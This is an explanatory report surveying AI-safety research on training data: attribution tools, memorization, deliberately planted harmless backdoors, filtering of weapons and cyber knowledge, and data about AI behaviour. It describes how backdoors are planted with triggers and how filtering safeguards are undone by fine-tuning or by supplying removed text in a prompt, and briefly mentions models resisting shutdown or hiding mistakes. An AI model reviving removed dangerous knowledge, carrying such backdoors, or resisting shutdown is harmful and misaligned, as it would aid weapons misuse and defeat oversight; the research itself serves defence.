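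The system reached an AUROC of 0.80 on datasets and stronger models that it had not seen. Given a randomly chosen case in which the behaviour emerged and one in which it didn't, it would assign the first a higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is mainly good at judging which datasets are dangerous, and has little ability to predict which models are most vulnerable to a given dataset.

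The team then used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public post-training dataset that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The forecasts helped a classifier choose 244 conversations to delete. For comparison, the team made another version with 244 conversations deleted at random. The table shows how much each version increased the share of misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions.

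| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

Forecast-based filtering beat no filtering on all three models, but random deletion did even better on GPT-4.1. On a fourth model, none of the versions had a measurable effect.

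The benefit is even less clear in realistic conversations. Chen and colleagues had another model hold 1,500 long conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge scored each version's behaviour from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning). Training on the unfiltered data raised the average score by 0.13 and training on the forecast-filtered data by 0.09, with overlapping error bars. After the team allowed for similar results within each kind of behaviour, the interval for the filtered version ran from −0.20 to +0.40, so the experiment can't establish that filtering helped. In shorter conversations, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

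Chen and colleagues also made a mixture in which they knew which examples were bad. A quarter of it was coding answers that were deliberately worse than they should have been. An ordinary classifier caught 2% of these, and adding the forecasts raised that to 21%.

All these tests used fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 examples. In a dataset that small, the forecaster can read 10–20% of the text, and the bad examples usually form a pattern it can detect. A sample of 200 documents from a corpus of 16 billion would almost certainly include none of 250 planted ones.

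## What can researchers learn from a corpus they can inspect?

With the full training data, researchers can look up where a model's words came from, or retrain the model without certain documents. They can also add their own text to the data, which is especially informative because they know exactly what the model was trained on and how often.

### Searching for a model's words

OLMoTrace, a free tool from AI2, highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For AI2's OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

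The tool is fast because AI2 builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. If the corpus doesn't contain the phrase, the search ends where the phrase would be, and one of the two neighbouring entries matches the start of the phrase for as long as any text in the corpus does. The tool therefore needs only one search per token of the answer to find the longest match starting at that token.

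OLMoTrace discards matches that lie inside longer ones. To find the least likely of the rest, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This step keeps long or unusual phrases and removes most stock phrases. OLMoTrace then fetches up to 10 documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server without graphics processors.

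A match between a model's answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer. In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from an American mathematics competition. One step in its working, that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared verbatim in its post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the method from thousands of other calculations, in which case deleting the line would not change the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

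Godey and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used AI2's search engine to look for questions from the MMLU exam. They found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they found than on the others, and Mistral 7B, trained on different data, scored 5.4 points higher. Both models may have memorised the questions, since Mistral's data may contain them too, or the questions may be easier.

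Exact matching also misses altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each renamed variable breaks the match.

### Estimating what a document contributed

Researchers who want causes try to estimate what would have happened without a document. The direct method is to delete it and train again, but nobody can do that for each of billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. If z is a training document and q is the text whose prediction the researcher wants to explain, then

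influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient, a list of how the loss changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change and determines how far the parameters would move if z were missing. A large positive result means removing z would make the model worse at predicting q.

The idea is easiest to check on a model with one parameter, such as the average height of 100 people. Let the loss for each person be half the squared distance from the average, so H is 1. If the average is 170 cm and one person is 200 cm tall, that person's gradient is −30. The method predicts that removing the person will change the average by −30/100, or −0.30 cm. The true change is −30/99, or about −0.303 cm.

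The effect of a single training document is much harder to estimate for language models. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use rough approximations. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers rarely train that long. And two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, so the effect is hard even to define.

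Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied such a method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training data, taken from C4. Retraining the model would have taken too much compute, so they gave the finished model one more training step on each passage TrackStar retrieved and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. TrackStar did better than BM25 by this measure, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential passages only mentioned similar names or the same kind of relationship.

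Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did retrain, using small models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on part of Common Corpus and a second on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern. They picked test sentences that only the first model got right, then checked what share of each method's 10 top-ranked documents contained the pattern. The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for pronouns such as "himself", where BM25, a keyword-search method, scored 100%.

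The methods did worse on facts. At most 35% of the top 10 sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a city and its country, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. However, the other sentences may also have mattered. When the team removed the sentences linking the two names, along with many that mentioned only one of them, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could apparently get most of its correct answers from other clues.

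Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC, a more exact method that predicts the effects of removing training examples by working backwards through every training update. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic, removed groups of examples, retrained, and compared the real effects with MAGIC's predictions. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that MAGIC ordered the effects perfectly. The correlation was 0.86–0.99 over windows of 100 training steps, but fell to 0.17–0.22, close to chance, over a full training run.

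Even the accurate rankings applied to only one run. When the team changed the random seed or other training settings, the new rankings of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. Findings about whole categories of text were much more stable. After the team deleted all the worked examples, the model scored 0 out of 200, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of that effect may be due to layout.

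Most other retraining checks are also small. The one in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) covered four test passages. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for planted errors. Its team put false facts into training data, deleted the 10 examples that each method ranked highest for each subject, and retrained. False answers were rarer when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler methods did.

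Attribution can now be run at a much larger scale than these checks. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Apertus's 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million post-training examples, but compared its results with retrained models only for a model with 124 million parameters. For now, a safety researcher could reasonably use attribution to suggest which kinds of document cause a behaviour, then test this by retraining without them. A particular web page's score is not enough evidence that the page caused the behaviour.

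### How often and when a model has to see a text

Pythia, which EleutherAI released in 2023, was the first widely used suite of models that all trained on the same public data in the same order, so a researcher can work out which documents any saved copy of a model had already trained on. But it is still hard to tell whether a model memorized a passage because the crawl repeated it, since the passages repeated most often may also be unusually simple or famous.

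In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing at random how many copies of each text to insert. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of DCLM's corpus. Each model has a second version whose data also includes book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. They inserted each text between 0 and 256 times, after removing 7,540 documents that already contained some of the material. The insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

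The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needed only about 16 copies of a biography to supply a missing personal detail almost every time, if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less, and larger models memorized more than smaller ones.

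The team also tested the effect of timing by training six more 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts present during only part of training. A model trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end. One trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This advice is of limited use for dangerous material, since a developer who has identified it can delete it.

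The finding on dilution seems to conflict with the poisoning study by Anthropic and others, in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every dataset size tested. This may be partly because the poisoning study generally used larger datasets to train larger models, which learn from fewer examples. Also, every planted document teaches the same simple rule, whereas remembering a biography requires learning its exact details.

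Researchers can also use the Hubble models to test whether outsiders can detect what a model was trained on. The table shows the best result for the largest model. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Copies in the training data | Chance of ranking an inserted book passage above one left out | Same for biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 4 | 62% | 69% |
| 16 | 81% | 90% |
| 64 | Over 99% | 100% |

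If a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders have almost no chance of showing that it contained a document that appeared only once. Wei and colleagues also tried three methods of making a finished model forget selected texts, and all three damaged its memory of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

### Harmless backdoors

A researcher can score a backdoor detector only on a model whose backdoors are known. Godey and colleagues put two harmless ones into their Gaperon models for this purpose. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch to German. The team added 25,600 examples of each to the pretraining data, and the models saw each example once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens.

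| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The team measured these rates on 1,000 new web pages. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive a realistically long pretraining run. It gives little evidence about how many documents an attacker would need, because it used 25,600, about 100 times as many as the poisoning study.

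In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used the models to study how the triggers work. They ran a model on text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head to find which mattered most. Between three and six of the top 10 heads were also among the top 10 for ordinary French or German text, when chance would give almost no overlap.

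These backdoors work largely through components that the model uses all the time, so detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model may miss them. However, a bilingual model switches languages anyway, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would work in the same way. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a newer set of poisoned models with several kinds of trigger and attack, and tests four methods for recovering the triggers.

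### One experiment built on another

Public data and models also let researchers start from each other's experiments. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on DCLM's corpus to test whether filtering the data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the models. The team released the models, which differed only in their training data.

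In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline, so they only had to pretrain the versions with altered data. They also published the documents they generated for the experiment, about 15 million stories, articles and papers in which an AI system behaves well or badly.

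In March 2026 OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini, its 2025 reasoning model, on 230,000 documents of each kind, about 340 million tokens. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect mostly failed to carry over to realistic tests. Without the public dataset, outsiders might have wondered whether OpenAI's documents were worse than the originals. But OpenAI's model is private, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. OpenAI also used far fewer tokens than Tice and colleagues and added them only after pretraining, so model size may not explain the difference in results.

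Kyle O'Brien worked on the first two of the three projects, and Tomek Korbak worked on the first and third. These personal contacts probably made the reuse easier, though anyone could have downloaded the same files.

### Cost, capability and missing data

Tice and colleagues report that each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, the rate the Olmo 3 team used, that is about $40,000. The Hubble project used 200,000 hours on the older A100, with support from NVIDIA and an American government programme. EleutherAI gives cost as one reason so few academic and nonprofit groups have studied pretraining.

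High costs also weaken the evidence, because teams often train only one model for each condition. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, show how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt, but not how much they would vary if the team retrained the model with a different random seed.

Fully open models are also less capable than the best models. In Godey and colleagues' tests from late 2025, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 46% of a set of short programming tasks, while Google's 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, Gemma, solved 87%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the OLMo version had been through only the first stage of post-training, but Gemma was also behind the best closed models. Newer projects such as Olmo 3 and Marin may narrow the gap. Until they do, researchers can't use fully open models to study behaviour that appears only in the most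 capable systems.

Public post-training data has another gap. Olmo 3's public collection of example conversations, which Tice and colleagues used, has 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (7%) concern safety. They come mainly from three datasets:

- WildGuardMix contains prompts and answers labelled by whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused.
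- WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that resemble them, so that a model does not learn to refuse everything suspicious.
- CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond the model's abilities.

All three mainly teach a model how to respond when a user asks for something it shouldn't provide. Tice and colleagues point out that all three target misuse and toxic language more than deception or power-seeking by the model. A team with a fully open model can therefore use public data to train it to refuse a request for malware, but would probably have to write its own examples to teach it not to hide a mistake from its user or resist being shut down.

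## Does removing dangerous knowledge from training data make models safer?

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers on users' prompts and the model's answers. The knowledge stays in the model's parameters, so users can sometimes reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the classifiers and fine-tune it to stop refusing. If developers remove the relevant text before pretraining, the model should never learn the knowledge that a jailbreak would extract.

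Experiments suggest that removing dangerous text from training data works for specialised scientific knowledge, takes little computing and does little harm to a model's other abilities. It gives much weaker protection against an attacker who can supply the model with the missing text.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's 2025 project on knowledge related to biological weapons, is the most detailed public test of this approach. To avoid working with dangerous material, the team used a proxy. They filtered out background knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, in subjects such as virology, and tested whether models still had it.

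The filter has two stages.

1. The team had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. A program searched every document for them and passed those with fewer than two, about 92% of the 410 million documents in the pretraining data.
2. A classifier called ModernBERT-Large, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. In an illustration from EleutherAI, the blocklist flags advice to cover your cough because it contains the word "pathogens", and the classifier clears it.

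The classifier played a smaller part in the main experiments than this design suggests. For both of the main filtered models, the team filtered the pretraining data with the blocklist alone and deleted every flagged document, about 35 million or 8.42% of the total. The two models differed only in midtraining. The "strong" filter again deleted every document the blocklist flagged, 9.36% of the total. The "weak" filter also used the classifier and deleted 4.96%.

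EleutherAI estimates that running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. The share would be smaller for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it. Filtering took a larger share of processor time. It occupied 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,900 processor-hours, compared with the roughly 20,000 that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size. The blocklist runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have been idle for part of that time.

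The team then trained its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models trained on some text twice to reach that total.

The standard test for these models, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, but always choosing the longest gets 46% right. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. It also used a second format, in which the model is never shown the options together and the team compares the probability it assigns to each. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline model, lists the scores. Random guessing would get 25% on all three tests in the table.

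| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

EleutherAI describes the filtered models as performing close to random chance, which is true when each answer is scored separately. On multiple-choice questions, however, the filters removed only 42–50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Part of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

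Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weak filter raised scores by 7 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers is very unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models may be due to chance.

Circuit breaking, in the last row, is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes an unwanted subject. It did at least as well as filtering on these tests but was far easier to undo. The team fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens from the biology papers used to build the blocklist, over about 10,000 training steps. The model with circuit breaking soon scored as high as the unfiltered model, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid its protection. The filtered models' scores rose with fine-tuning on the biology papers but were still below the unfiltered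 model's at the end, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made no difference.

The team also tried adding false biology to the midtraining data. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' test scores. EleutherAI suspects that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

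### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They compared six ways of finding this text, from matching a list of names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content. They scored most of these methods with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Claude scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

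Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model and tried Claude as a second check. Adding Claude made the filter worse, and a model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team had tested the classifiers on documents written by Claude, which may be quite unlike real web pages.

The small model worked better alone. Accuracy on questions about harmful subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would get 25%. The share of the lead over guessing that remained was

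(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67,

which is why Anthropic reports a 33% reduction. In plain terms, the model answered about three fewer questions in a hundred correctly. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy.

The study by Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*. They did not publish the model's size or how much text they removed, and they left fine-tuning attacks to future work. Their unfiltered model also knew little about the subject. But both teams, using different filters, found that filtering clearly reduced the unwanted knowledge with little damage to the models' other abilities.

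### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents, so if an article on hydroponic farming has one sentence about food poisoning, the filter must either keep that sentence or delete the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

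They tested two versions. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. The pretraining loss becomes

L = −(1/T) · Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the other version, removal, the team also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it at all. Removal makes sentences harder to follow, but it prevents the model from learning about medicine from the context.

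Labelling single tokens is difficult because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford started from an existing tool that breaks down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model into features, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. They used these labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters, small enough to run on the whole corpus.

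For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

The slowdown grew with model size because unfiltered models get better at medicine faster as they grow. Suppose the loss on medical text falls with training compute C as a·C^(−α) without filtering and b·C^(−β) with it, where β is smaller than α. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one at a compute C′ for which a·C′^(−α) = b·C^(−β). The slowdown is then

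C / C′ = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α),

which keeps growing as C grows. If β were half of α, for example, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

The figure of 7,000 appears to rely on extending the trend line beyond the models tested. These ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the team increased the training text in proportion, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The smallest model therefore used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute, and an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 would be smaller than any in the series. A slowdown of 7,000 also does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge, because fine-tuning takes much less compute.

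Filtering could also make a model harder to control if the model no longer recognises the subjects it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

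### Viral proteins

Biologists train similar models on proteins and genomes, which are written as strings of letters. These models help design medicines, but they could also help design pathogens, and most are open-weight. The usual safeguard has been to filter the training data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins.

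In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, then measuring how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. The table shows how much the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose from the smallest model to the largest.

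| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtering therefore limited the models' improvement on viruses without affecting their performance on anything else. However, most of the effect was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. This may be because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses and had less ability on other families for filtering to remove.

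The safeguard was also cheap to undo. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, the largest one matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of $47–79. The cost rose with model size, from just over a dollar for the 150-million-parameter model. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each condition and used a single model design, but the recovery was so cheap that neither limitation changes the conclusion much. An attacker could also easily find the data, because most of it is in public databases.

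### Filtering in released models

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks, and kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

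That is a drop of about a tenth. The unfiltered version scored near the top of the scale, so the test may understate the difference on harder tasks. But the filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which was already capable at hacking. When British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

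Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still make attacks easier for people who previously had no access to such a capable model. The 9.5-point drop is evidence that filtering slowed the growth of a dangerous skill in a large modern model, but filtering did not remove the skill.

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, focusing on what its documentation calls "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite research that found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that success depends on details of the method, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much compute the filtering used, so outsiders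 can't tell why one filter works and another fails.

### Attackers who supply the missing knowledge

A model can use knowledge it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Models with circuit breaking couldn't answer even when the answer was in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods prevented correct answers once the team had fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

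This matters more now that many models can search the web. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replied that anyone with a search engine could read the same pages without a model's help. That is a fair point about a chatbot that summarises a page, but it is less convincing for an agent that can plan and carry out long pieces of work for its user.

Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, no longer accepts the reply. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the knowledge in the prompt. He thought his paper had been too favourable and should have put more effort into showing how the defence fails. He also said he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in mid-2025. AI agents that run his experiments help him enormously even though he can program, so models clearly provide more than access to information.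 He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and he worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. He would like them to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material it is given.

O'Brien's argument applies mainly to open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can keep some pages out of its search results and watch for misuse. It could also give vetted biologists a database of the missing papers, which would make the weakness a useful way to control access. But a provider with completely reliable monitoring would have little need to filter training data.

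Fine-tuning is the other way to restore the knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing, and conclude that anyone with the right data could reverse the safeguard for under $100. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one when the runs ended. But EleutherAI concedes that an attacker who can fine-tune a model could easily continue for a few thousand more steps.

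Rathi and Radford also found that ordinary document filtering was easier to reverse than token removal. After document filtering, restoring medical knowledge to their largest model took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method for making a finished model forget a subject. It took 13 times as many after token removal.

An attacker who wants to restore the removed knowledge needs good data, which may be much harder to get than computing power. WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000, and they cover only harmless background knowledge. Collecting text that teaches real weapons work would take more expertise, though nobody has measured how much of this text an attacker would need. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard the removed text is to find again. Viral protein sequences are easy to find online, but an expert's selection of papers is hard to find unless somebody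 publishes it. EleutherAI released its filtering code but, for this reason, withheld the documents it had removed.

### Inference and shared skills

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from the general biology and chemistry that a filter leaves in. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models combined hints scattered across their training data into knowledge that no single document contained. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from filtered data.

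The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in both the medical and the protein experiments, whereas it should have shrunk if larger models could infer the missing knowledge. With narrower filters, the protein models lost ability mostly on the viral families that the team had removed, and stayed good at the rest. However, the largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and the tests mainly measured prediction and recall, so the results are little guide to a much larger model that can reason through a problem for hours. Such a model would probably still struggle with the practical details of laboratory work that people learn by trial and error, but it would easily reconstruct a textbook principle.

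Some dangerous skills are also useful. The ability to find software vulnerabilities, for example, helps both attackers and the programmers who fix them. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and has failed on narrower scientific topics. But removing a whole field also harms legitimate users the most. A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to a vaccine laboratory as well as to a bioweapons programme.

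*Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence that filtering can do little damage to a model's other knowledge. In the weak-filter version, the team replaced deleted midtraining documents with biology that the classifier had cleared, and scores on general-knowledge tests barely fell. But those tests used ordinary exam questions, which would not detect the loss of specialist knowledge that a working virologist needs.

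Kimi K3.1 Pro probably shows the same trade-off in cybersecurity. Moonshot left the general coding data in, and the model kept most of its hacking ability. A stricter filter might have removed more of that ability, but it might also have made the model worse at securing software, which Moonshot presents as a benefit of open weights.

### Removable modules

A filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge. A developer that wants one version for the public and another for vetted virologists has to train two models or continue training a copy of the filtered one on the removed text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, an alternative developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM confines each dangerous subject to its own part of the model.

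GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each subject. On ordinary text, the model trains in the usual way. On virology text, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but the training program updates only the virology module. Deleting that module later removes most of the model's virology knowledge. With four subjects, each of which can be kept or removed, a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would require 16 separate runs.

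The tested modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In a test with a small amount of malicious data, the deleted knowledge was also about as hard to restore as filtered knowledge.

GRAM has most of the same weaknesses as filtering. The developer still has to identify the dangerous text so that the training program updates the right module. A model without its virology module can still read a virology paper in the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate. It has not used GRAM in any released model, and the tests measured only how well the models predicted text. GRAM also creates a new risk for developers, because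 somebody could steal the complete model.

GRAM's main advantage is cost. It would suit a company that hosts its models and has both public and specialist customers. A developer releasing open weights would have to delete the modules first, and the public would get much the same protection as from filtering.

### When filtering is worth its cost

Filtering uses less than 1% of training compute, so compute is rarely a good reason not to filter. Even a filter that makes misuse only slightly harder requires few resources compared with most other safety measures. The loss of usefulness to legitimate users matters more, as does whether an attacker could easily put the knowledge back.

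Filtering is most worthwhile for technical knowledge that few users need and that is hard to collect, such as specialised work on dangerous pathogens. It is less worthwhile for cybersecurity, where many users need the skill, and for viral proteins, where the data is freely available. Even there, filtering may stop misuse by people who lack the time or expertise to fine-tune a model.

Filtering appears to be a poor way to prevent bad behaviour. When researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into giving harmful answers, even after safety training. EleutherAI tested some of these models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. According to the team, insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text, while the details of a laboratory method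 appear in only a few documents. Filtering text about how AI systems behave may work differently from both cases.

Filtering training data is more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because few other safeguards still work once people can modify the model. Developers also have to decide what to filter before pretraining. A company can improve a hosted model's classifiers at any time, but if it discovers after pretraining that its filter missed something important, it may have to retrain the model from scratch.

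## Does text about AI change how a trained model behaves?

Training corpora contain a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people, news about chatbots, and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model learns to predict this text, so when a developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs described there. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment when the resulting behaviour goes against the developer's intentions or people's interests. If this hypothesis is right, curators could improve a model's behaviour by changing the text about AI in its corpus.

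The evidence so far shows that text about AI strongly affects how small models answer questions about what an AI should do. Whether it affects what larger models do in realistic situations seems to depend on later training.

### Four models with different text about AI

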